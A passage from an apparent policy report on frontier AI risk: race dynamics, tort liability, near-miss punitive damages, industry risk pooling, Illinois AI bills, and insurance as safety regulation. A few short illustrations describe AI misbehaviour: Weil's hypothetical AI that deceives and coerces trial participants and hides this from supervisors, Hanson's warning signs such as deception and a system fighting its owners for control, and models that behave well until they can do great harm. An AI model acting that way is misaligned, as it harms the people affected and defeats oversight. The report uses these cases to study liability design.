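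It is hard to tell how much the decision cost Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company had released new models on 9 November, so the delay held back nothing that was ready to sell. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors welcomed or accepted the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

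Outsiders also have to take the dates largely on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

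This matters for cooperation because a company can match a rival's safety measures only if it can see them. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Companies trust each other, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose a lot if none does, risk little by cooperating alone, and gain little by cheating while the others cooperate. A six-week delay limits what Anthropic risks, but it does little to build trust if rivals can't verify it.

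### What one firm's restraint can and cannot buy

The effect of a leader slowing down depends on which teams are behind it. If a third team joins the earlier race in which everyone knows the teams' capabilities and e = 1, the capabilities might be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The leader then wins with safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the leader insists on complete safety instead, it can no longer win, and the other two race each other. They are only 0.1 apart, so the new winner's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent.

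Without the third team, the leader's caution would help, because the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.7 and the chance of disaster would fall to about 30 per cent. One firm's restraint can therefore make the eventual winner more or less careful, depending on whether there is a third team. Frontier AI is more like the three-team case because several developers are close competitors, although a six-week delay is a much smaller step than dropping out.

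Anthropic has made the same point about a longer pause. Downes (2026), commenting on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes its statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider public deliberation that is missing. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses probabilities to present the case for continuing. If a developer thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well in its own hands and a 60 per cent chance in a rival's, it will conclude that stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. But developers cannot all be right if each believes it is the safest.

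A firm acting alone can buy better protection for its own models. Securing the weights also keeps a thief from getting a frontier model without paying to train one. In the race model, a wider gap lets the leader take more safety precautions, so protecting a lead can be good for safety as well as for business.

A firm can also set an example that others copy. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. thezvi welcomed both commitments but found that neither company was giving the full access it had promised, partly because each had intellectual property to protect. Giving this kind of access slows a developer much less than a long delay does, so rivals had less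 reason to refuse.

Slowing the arrival of dangerous capabilities takes much more than one postponed training run. Anthropic is also trying out a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule while AI takes over more of that research would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay full automation by about two months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

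## Liability as a substitute: making the developer pay afterwards

Liability law gives a developer a financial reason to protect strangers and lets it choose its own precautions. Safety regulation sets requirements in advance and enforces them whether or not anyone gets hurt. We can't choose between the two just by proving that a market supplies too little safety, because regulators can also get things wrong.

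### Four tests for choosing between courts and regulators

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell proposed four tests: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm can pay for it, whether that party may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Frontier AI developers generally understand their risks better than officials do, so liability lets them choose the precautions that reduce risk most for the money. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives the example of a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a fixed size, which would miss a smaller model that a new design had made just as dangerous. But developers can still know very little about these risks, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage them from learning more, for example through research on models deliberately built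 to misbehave. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, makers of other dangerous products also have an incentive to avoid learning about risks, but regulators can order them to test.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when the harm exceeds the one or two trillion dollars that a leading developer could lose, because the developer could not pay for the rest. A regulator can forbid an unsafe release however little money the company has. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer awaiting a ruinous verdict may take more risks. If it is likely to go bankrupt anyway, a second disaster would cost it little, while a risky new product might earn enough to save it.

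Firms escape lawsuits when harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs that show who used it and how. Once anyone can download the model, the victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attackers used. The riskier way of releasing a model can therefore be harder to sue over. Liability also could not be enforced after an extinction, because no courts would remain.

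Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation for rare accidents, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must also visit firms that never have an accident. This advantage is small for frontier AI, where there are few firms to inspect. If a regulator cost $500 million a year and the industry carried a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of a $5 trillion disaster, the regulator would pay for itself by reducing that risk by a tenth.

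By these tests, liability suits some harms better than others. It suits a chatbot that gives a customer bad medical advice, since the victim knows whom to sue and the developer can pay. For an engineered pathogen, the developer may still know most about the risk, but it couldn't pay for the harm and might not be sued. Shavell thought society would often do best to use both liability and regulation.

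### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to American AI developers today. A victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury that the law compensates.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to disable a hospital's computer systems. To recover damages from the developer, the hospital must identify the model, show that the criminals would have failed without it, and connect the attack to something the developer did wrong. Proving that the developer skipped a month of testing is not enough if the tests would have missed the problem. If the hospital has an even chance of proving each of these three points, it wins one time in eight, and the developer can expect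 to pay for an eighth of the harm. The firm in the earlier example would buy moderate care only if it expected to pay for at least 60 per cent.

The criminals' part in the attack also makes it harder to hold the developer liable, because courts often decide that the seller of an ordinary product owes no duty to people whom a customer injures with it. Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers need not check whether buyers have driving licences. Courts are stricter about failures to secure very dangerous things. The Florida Supreme Court, for instance, recognised a laboratory's duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal use. A developer that let thieves copy a model able to design pathogens would be like the laboratory, while one whose public model taught a burglar to write code would be more like the car dealer. Many cases of misuse will fall between the two.

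Judges can make it easier for victims to prove their case. When people harmed by the drug DES could not show which company had made the doses involved, courts allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. Ramakrishnan expects judges to relax the rules of proof for AI too where a developer was clearly careless. He also proposes letting juries infer carelessness from an egregious malfunction, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide.

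The early lawsuits are weak evidence of how courts would treat a catastrophe. Many concern chatbot users who died by suicide, and there is no doubt about which product they used. In one of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product, which made product liability claims possible as well as negligence claims. But product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a stolen model or one that escaped while its developer was using it internally.

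### Strict liability or negligence

Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply it to uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples, and would treat frontier AI in much the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

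Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived and worried that strict liability might hinder innovation. Weil thinks the basic problem is an externality and the obvious remedy is to charge developers for the risks they create.

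Weil argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they need not decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. It also gives developers a reason to invent better safety methods. Under negligence, a developer that follows established safety practices has already done enough to avoid liability, so a better method would not reduce what it owes. Under strict liability, the same developer pays for every accident, so it gains from any method that prevents one. This incentive matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe.

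Weil also argues that negligence law misses activity that is dangerous even when a firm is careful. A lorry driver who takes a long scenic route puts more pedestrians at risk, but no court would call the detour negligent. Weil thinks developers could likewise escape liability if a model failed in a way that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as negligent, as they have with drugs too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that told a jury it had released a model whose dangers it could not control would invite punitive damages, an extra award meant to punish and deter. This reply works well for a release that looked reckless at the time, but less well for one that looked reasonable and was still very risky.

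Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can work better than strict liability when a firm can't pay for the damage it causes. A strictly liable firm goes bankrupt after a huge accident however careful it was, but under negligence it may survive if it was careful enough. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programmes, and an accident would do $200 billion of damage. The table shows what each programme would cost, assuming that a court always recognises whether the firm met the required standard.

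| Safety programme | Price | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Cost to the firm under strict liability | Cost under negligence if courts require the advanced programme | Cost under negligence if courts require the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
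| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme. Under strict liability, the firm buys the basic one, at a cost of $60 million. Under negligence, it buys the advanced programme if that is what courts require, since spending $50 million frees it from all liability. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, the firm buys the basic one and accepts the risk of bankruptcy. Negligence therefore helps here only if courts require less than the comprehensive programme. The firm would find the comprehensive programme worthwhile only if it had more than $30 billion at stake under negligence, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability, so negligence has a modest advantage.

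The two sides are closer than they were, since both accept that liability needs other policies alongside it. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that tort law should come first. By 2026 he considered regulation in advance urgent, because dangerous capabilities were emerging and liability discouraged companies from investigating them. He now defends negligence as the better foundation for tort law, but doesn't think tort law can be the main protection against catastrophe. Weil would still put liability at the centre, with other policies around it.

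### Benefits the developer never collects

Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, but the developer receives only part of the benefit. It may earn a few dollars in fees when its model helps a doctor diagnose a rare disease and save a life. If the developer must pay for every death that follows a reasonable but mistaken suggestion, it may withdraw a service that saves more people than it harms.

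Suppose a release would bring the developer $5 billion in profit and the public $20 billion in benefits that the developer can't charge for. Even with reasonable precautions, the release would also cause an expected $10 billion in harm. Society would gain $15 billion, but a strictly liable developer would lose $5 billion and cancel the release. Under negligence, the developer would go ahead. If the uncollected benefits were only $2 billion, the release would leave society $3 billion worse off. Strict liability would then correctly prevent it, while negligence would allow it unless a court judged the release itself unreasonable. So the argument depends on how large the uncollected benefits are compared with the harm that remains.

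Weil answers that the government should pay for benefits separately, through grants, prizes and tax credits. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change how the developer designs its model. A strictly liable developer has reason to make its model refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine, however much public money the company receives. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and no agency could run such subsidies for everything a general-purpose model does. He adds that liability probably drove some useful vaccines off the market.

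Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, finds a similar problem in product liability. A safety feature whose goal is to "filter harmful content" malfunctions, in the legal sense, whenever harmful content gets through, however well the developer designed it. Strict liability for malfunctions therefore acts as a "perfection tax" on safety features.

These objections are strongest against a rule that covers every harm. A rule limited to catastrophes would not affect the doctor's assistant or the question about doses, and few people would lose anything useful if models refused to help make pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that harmful help is hard to separate from useful help in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both benefit from finding flaws in software. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, accept that no single rule fits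 every AI harm, and would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation to different kinds.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Victims cannot collect damages under either rule after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. Weil proposes collecting earlier, after near misses, which are limited accidents with the same causes as a possible catastrophe. A developer that caused a near miss would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk it had taken.

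Suppose a certain kind of carelessness leads to a near miss with probability n each year and to a catastrophe with probability c. The catastrophe would do harm H, so its expected harm is cH. If a court adds a penalty P to each near miss, the developer expects to pay nP. The two amounts are equal when

P = (c/n)H.

If there is one $10 trillion catastrophe for every 1,000 near misses, the penalty for each near miss is $10 billion. A developer whose near miss did $10 million of damage would owe $10.01 billion. Over 1,000 near misses, the penalties would add up to $10 trillion, the harm from the one catastrophe. The developer would face the full expected cost of its carelessness, although it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

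The table shows how the penalty changes with the number of near misses. The last column is based on the loss of every American life, valued at $10 million each, for a total of $3,300 trillion.

| Near misses for each catastrophe | Penalty for each near miss, if the catastrophe costs $10 trillion | Penalty for each near miss, if it costs $3,300 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 trillion | $330 trillion |
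| 100 | $100 billion | $33 trillion |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| 10,000 | $1 billion | $330 billion |

A developer with $2 trillion to lose could pay the full penalty in every row of the middle column. For the larger catastrophe, it could do so only if there were at least 1,650 near misses per catastrophe. Weil's method therefore extends liability well beyond a developer's assets, but it requires more near misses per catastrophe when the catastrophe is larger.

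Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

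That is the right amount only if every such use of the system ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the formula gives a penalty of $20 billion, because the developer pays nothing the other nine times. A jury would need to estimate how often carelessness like this is discovered as well as how dangerous it is.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more mechanical method in *Foom Liability* (2023). ("Foom" is a nickname for an AI system improving itself explosively.) Hanson would make developers strictly liable for certain harms and set the damages at

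D = (M + H)F^N.

In this formula, H is the harm the victims suffered, M is a fixed amount, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deliberate deception, poor monitoring by the owner, and a system fighting its owners for control of itself.

Suppose three of the signs contributed to the harm in Weil's clinical trial. With M close to zero and F set at 3, the developer would owe 27 times the harm, or $270 million. If F were 5.9, it would owe about as much as under Weil's method. Hanson's jury only has to count warning signs, which is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, but whoever chooses F has to guess instead. The list also includes acting as an agent and handling a wide range of tasks. These are now ordinary selling points, so a routine accident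 with a commercial AI agent could lead to a large multiplier. Under Weil's method, a jury could treat that accident differently from a dangerous one, provided it understood the difference.

### Where near-miss penalties could fail

Weil acknowledges that the method fails if near misses are unlikely. A model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage would give the courts nothing to punish. The intrusions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026 are some evidence that models fail in limited ways first. But somebody has to sue, and a company that suffered little damage may not bother. And an early failure of one kind doesn't guarantee a warning before failures of other kinds.

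Developers might also suppress the warnings without fixing their causes. Suppose a developer expects one near miss a year, at a penalty of $10 billion. A patch that stops nine-tenths of the small failures but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged would cut its expected annual bill to $1 billion, and the public would be almost as unsafe as before. The court should then raise the penalty tenfold, because there would now be only 100 near misses for each catastrophe, but it would have fewer cases to show that the ratio had changed.

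Concealing an incident would have a similar effect, and a $10 billion penalty makes concealment much more tempting. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for or report harmful incidents, and personal liability for directors who had no independent investigators before a catastrophe. These measures would help if someone eventually discovered the incident.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but they would still be bound by the constitutional guarantee of due process, which the US Supreme Court has used to limit punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The ratio in Weil's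 clinical trial is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the punitive damages would be $90 million, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion the method requires.

Courts would also have to guess how likely a catastrophe was. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts that Friedman cites, the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 per cent, and a tenth of them put it at 25 per cent or higher. Each side in a lawsuit could easily find a qualified witness to support its figure. Weil reasonably replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and must do it before the failure has shown what went wrong. Random errors also matter less than they might seem, because a developer responds to the average penalty it expects. If juries are equally likely to award $5 billion or $15 billion, the average is still $10 billion. Penalties would be wrong on average if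 juries consistently dismissed a danger they had never seen, or consistently panicked about it.

For liability to work, a developer would also have to expect the penalty before any court had imposed one. Weil therefore wants legislation rather than a long wait for test cases, and compulsory insurance to make developers pay for risk from the day they release a model.

### Making rivals share the bill

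Friedman addresses the same gap between the harm and the developer's assets with a proposal called shared residual liability. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay in full, the rest of the industry would have to pay the remainder. American states have a similar arrangement for insurers, in which the surviving companies contribute when one fails.

Suppose a developer causes $3 trillion of harm but can pay only $1 trillion. Four rivals would owe the remaining $2 trillion. With shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, they would owe $800 billion, $600 billion, $400 billion and $200 billion. A formula would set each company's share by its riskiness, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

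If rivals paid only after the careless developer had lost everything, that developer would still lose $1 trillion, so its own incentive would stay the same. The scheme works by changing the rivals' incentives. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of the accident would cost the rival with the largest share an expected $800 million a year, giving it good reason to watch the careless developer and share safety tools with it. Friedman expects developers to agree on common safety practices and outside audits. They might also form a mutual insurer, owned by its members, as many large American law firms have done for professional liability.

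It is less clear how the rivals would make a careless developer change its practices. They could refuse it membership of their mutual insurer but could not stop it from releasing a model. Useful monitoring would also require access to one another's secrets, and Anthropic and OpenAI have so far held back some access even from outside evaluators. Friedman proposes exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, but that would make it harder to challenge an agreement that also kept out newcomers.

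The formula uses computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size better than how careful it is. A large, cautious developer could therefore owe more than a small, reckless one, and could reduce its share by shrinking its business without making any model safer. If a verdict against one developer could cost the others $2 trillion, they would also all have reason to help it defeat the lawsuit, including by paying for its lawyers.

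Friedman discusses moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will pay for the loss. The simplest protection is to let the responsible firm go bankrupt before anyone else contributes. But he thinks it may sometimes be better to keep that firm alive, for example if it is close to a major safety breakthrough or if a less scrupulous company might buy what is left of it. Rivals would then start paying before the firm went bankrupt, perhaps through a loan. A developer that expected such a rescue would have less to fear from an accident.

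Pooling would raise the limit on what victims could recover but not remove it. The leading developers' combined market value probably exceeds $10 trillion, but much of it could disappear after an AI catastrophe. For comparison, Friedman uses an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Friedman also stresses that the scheme needs effective liability law, because rivals have little to fear if courts rarely find the first developer liable.

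### What Senate Bill 3444 revealed

In 2026 Illinois considered removing much of that underlying liability. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Senate Bill 3444) would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would have applied if a model helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if it acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person.

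To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its assessments of the model. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and precautions, but the bill set no minimum standard for them. A developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. It lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was only negligent.

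The bill would have created a strange incentive. A developer whose negligence led to $900 million of damage could have owed the full amount, but if the same negligence led to $1.1 billion of damage in one of the ways the bill covered, the developer could have owed nothing.

*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. OpenAI's statement in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* addressed consistent safety rules across the states but did not mention the bill's protection from lawsuits. Anthropic opposed the bill, objecting to "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026), and supported a different bill with independent audits, according to CBS News.

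OpenAI's support suggests that it saw liability for catastrophes as a real cost, which liability must be to change behaviour. But OpenAI may have cared more about having the same rules in every state. Anthropic's opposition is harder to interpret, because the bill would have protected Anthropic too. It may have wanted developers to remain accountable, expected its rivals to face more lawsuits than it would, or valued its reputation for safety among customers and recruits. A public position on one state's bill is also easy for a company to take, so neither position is strong evidence of how much the companies would pay to avoid liability.

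Senate Bill 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Legislators instead passed Senate Bill 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). The governor signed it on 6 July (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026).

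The new law does not give victims a new right to sue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million for each violation. At its 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic took in that much in about 36 minutes. Any larger financial threat to a careless developer still has to come from ordinary negligence law, which the defeat of Senate Bill 3444 left in place.

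## When insurance has reduced accidents, and when it has not

A court makes a careless firm pay after an accident, when the firm may have no money left. An insurer collects its premium beforehand and loses money if it misjudges the firm, so it has reason to find out how careful its customers are and charge the careless ones more. Private insurers can therefore do some of a regulator's work. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because an insured firm has less to lose from an accident.

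### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer can charge a firm more if its equipment is old or its accident record is poor. It can make the firm pay the first part of any loss, the deductible. It can also send inspectors, require particular precautions, or refuse to insure the firm, which may put it out of business if it can't operate without cover. After an accident, the insurer can withhold payment if the firm broke the terms of its policy. *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, sorts the methods of liability insurers into seven categories.

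Some insurers also pay for research and lobby for stricter laws. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, gives the example of American car insurers, which developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid for any accident it prevents, so it has a reason to want fewer accidents even though the fear of them is why people buy insurance.

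The accident example from the start shows when these methods work. An accident causes harm of 100, and moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance of an accident from 15 to 10 per cent. If a fully insured firm pays the same premium however careful it is, care costs it 3 and saves it nothing, so it takes none. If the premium equals the expected harm, moderate care lowers the premium from 15 to 10, so the firm takes moderate care, spending 3 to save 5.

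An insurer that can't observe care has to rely on the deductible to encourage it. With a deductible of d, moderate care saves the firm 0.05d on average, which is more than the 3 it costs only if d is above 60. So the insurer can keep the firm careful only by leaving most of the loss uninsured.

According to Trout, insurance improves safety overall when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the care that firms give up because they are covered. Insurers have more room to improve safety when firms were careless to begin with. In the example, an uninsured firm with assets of only 40 takes no care, because its expected cost is 6 without care and 7 with moderate care. If the law makes it buy full cover at a premium that matches its risk, it takes moderate care, because its total cost is then 13 with moderate care and 15 without. A firm that could pay for all the harm would have taken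 moderate care anyway, so insurance can't make it more careful and may make it less careful.

The poorer firm would never choose this cover, because it more than doubles the firm's costs. The firms whose behaviour insurance could improve most are therefore often the least willing to buy it, so the Texas bonding rule for oil drillers had to be compulsory.

### The dispute over insurers as regulators

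The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can be better than governments at collecting and using the information that good safety rules require. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators are not paid for performance. An insurer that sets its standards too low pays for the resulting accidents.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also legal scholars, think that insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance creates. In their view, a deductible is just the part of a loss that the customer has not insured. They also point out that competition discourages prevention. If an insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the factory a lower premium and win it as a customer. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a great deal, but he accepts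 the point about competition and cites research suggesting that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm by helping its customers avoid blame. Trout cites research which found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits instead of improving the workplace. He considers this the worst way for insurance to fail as regulation, and thinks strict liability would make it less common because lawyers would have less to dispute.

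Both sides agree that specialist insurers can reduce losses. Most of the best-known successes involve mutual insurers, whose member firms gain directly when there are fewer accidents and often know which other members are careless.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Some of the best evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from underground fuel tanks, most of them at filling stations. Steel tanks rust, and leaking fuel can contaminate drinking water. From the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak, either through private insurance or through a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that raised most of their money from fuel taxes and charged every owner the same small fee, typically about $100 a tank each year, whether the tanks were new or rusting.

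By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared what happened next in the three states.

Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's basic premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a past leak added 10 to 20 per cent. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved its owner premiums with a present value of more than $5,300 over 30 years.

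| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal law required owners to upgrade or close their old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's original rate. With about 26,000 sites, Michigan avoided some 400 leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 for each cleanup, that saved about $400 million.

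Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leaks had fallen by the same percentage as those in Illinois, it would have had about 3.5 per 100 sites. By that measure, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200, which is still a large effect.

Owners could also have started hiding leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, though they can't rule it out. The fine for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, an insurer could cancel an owner's cover for hiding one, and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank.

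About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. Their owners used fewer tanks and kept the number of tanks over 20 years old steady, while that number rose by 31 per cent at similar sites in Illinois. The premiums help explain this, since replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early cost an owner roughly $2,700 but saved about $3,300 in premiums. The other half came from sites that eventually closed. About the same share of sites closed in both states, but the ones that closed in Michigan were more prone to leaks.

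Owners in all three states had cover, so the study shows that insurance priced by risk prevents more accidents than insurance that isn't, but not whether insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) addresses that question with a theoretical argument. Small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt, and can ignore safety rules if the regulator has too few inspectors. With compulsory insurance, the regulator only has to check that each firm has a policy.

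Tanks were unusually well suited to insurance. Leaks were common enough to give insurers plenty of data, and insurers could afford to pay for them. Engineers knew what caused leaks and how to prevent them, and an insurer could learn a tank's age and material from a form. Federal law also required owners to have coverage.

### When nobody yet knows what works

Insurers can sometimes find out for themselves which precautions work. In the 1890s, electrical equipment was causing fires that nobody had much experience preventing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how property insurers responded by founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. The organization wrote standards for electrical and fire safety equipment, tested products against them and certified those that passed. Retailers and large buyers came to expect its mark, which gave manufacturers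 a reason to meet the standards even though no law required it.

Some of the standards later became law. In 1996, for example, Underwriters Laboratories introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect a dangerous electrical arc. The American electrical code required such devices from 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of all electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, but much else changed in that time, so the fall is weak evidence of the standard's effect.

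Malpractice insurers did something similar for anaesthesia. With the American Society of Anesthesiologists, they pooled confidential claims records, studied what had gone wrong and published better practices. Insurers then cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who adopted them. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues write that experts widely regard this work as a major reason for the fall, though nobody can isolate its effect from other improvements in medicine as clearly as in Yin and colleagues' comparison of Michigan and Illinois.

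Both cases depended on competing insurers sharing the cost of research or the data behind it, so none had to pay alone for work that would also help its rivals.

### Why cyber insurers changed less

Cyber insurers have been trying to reduce their customers' risks for more than two decades. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that these efforts have been largely ineffective.

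A company's computer security is much harder to judge than a fuel tank. A customer can truthfully report that it uses encryption and still have set it up badly. Insurers mostly rely on questionnaires that miss such details, partly because a customer who dislikes a thorough inspection can go to a less demanding insurer. Most premiums therefore depend on revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security often gets no discount.

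Insurers also lacked data. For years, American companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers also changed their methods. A surge in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout blames the unusually heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, when staff suddenly began working from home, but the pandemic can't explain the claims from 2019.

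Insurers learned less than they could have even from their own claims. They supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of a cyberattack, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because a victim might use the record in a lawsuit. This may lower the cost of the claim, but it deprives insurers of evidence that could help prevent later attacks.

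Cyber insurance has still been profitable. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet Trout reports that they paid out only about a third of that year's premiums in claims. An insurer can make money by charging the right price on average and limiting how much it will pay after the largest attacks, but to make its customers safer, it also has to tell careful customers from careless ones.

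Cyber insurance has probably not made companies much more careless either. According to Trout and colleagues, it covers only 28 per cent of an insured business's losses in the average breach. A business that bears the other 72 per cent still has good reason to protect itself.

Insurers have improved since then. Many now require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and in 2021 several large insurers formed a company to pool their data. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have reduced the surge in ransomware by agreeing on minimum requirements earlier. The evidence against cyber insurers is also mostly about how they set prices and collect information. A comparison of attacks on similar companies with and without cover would be stronger evidence.

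### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

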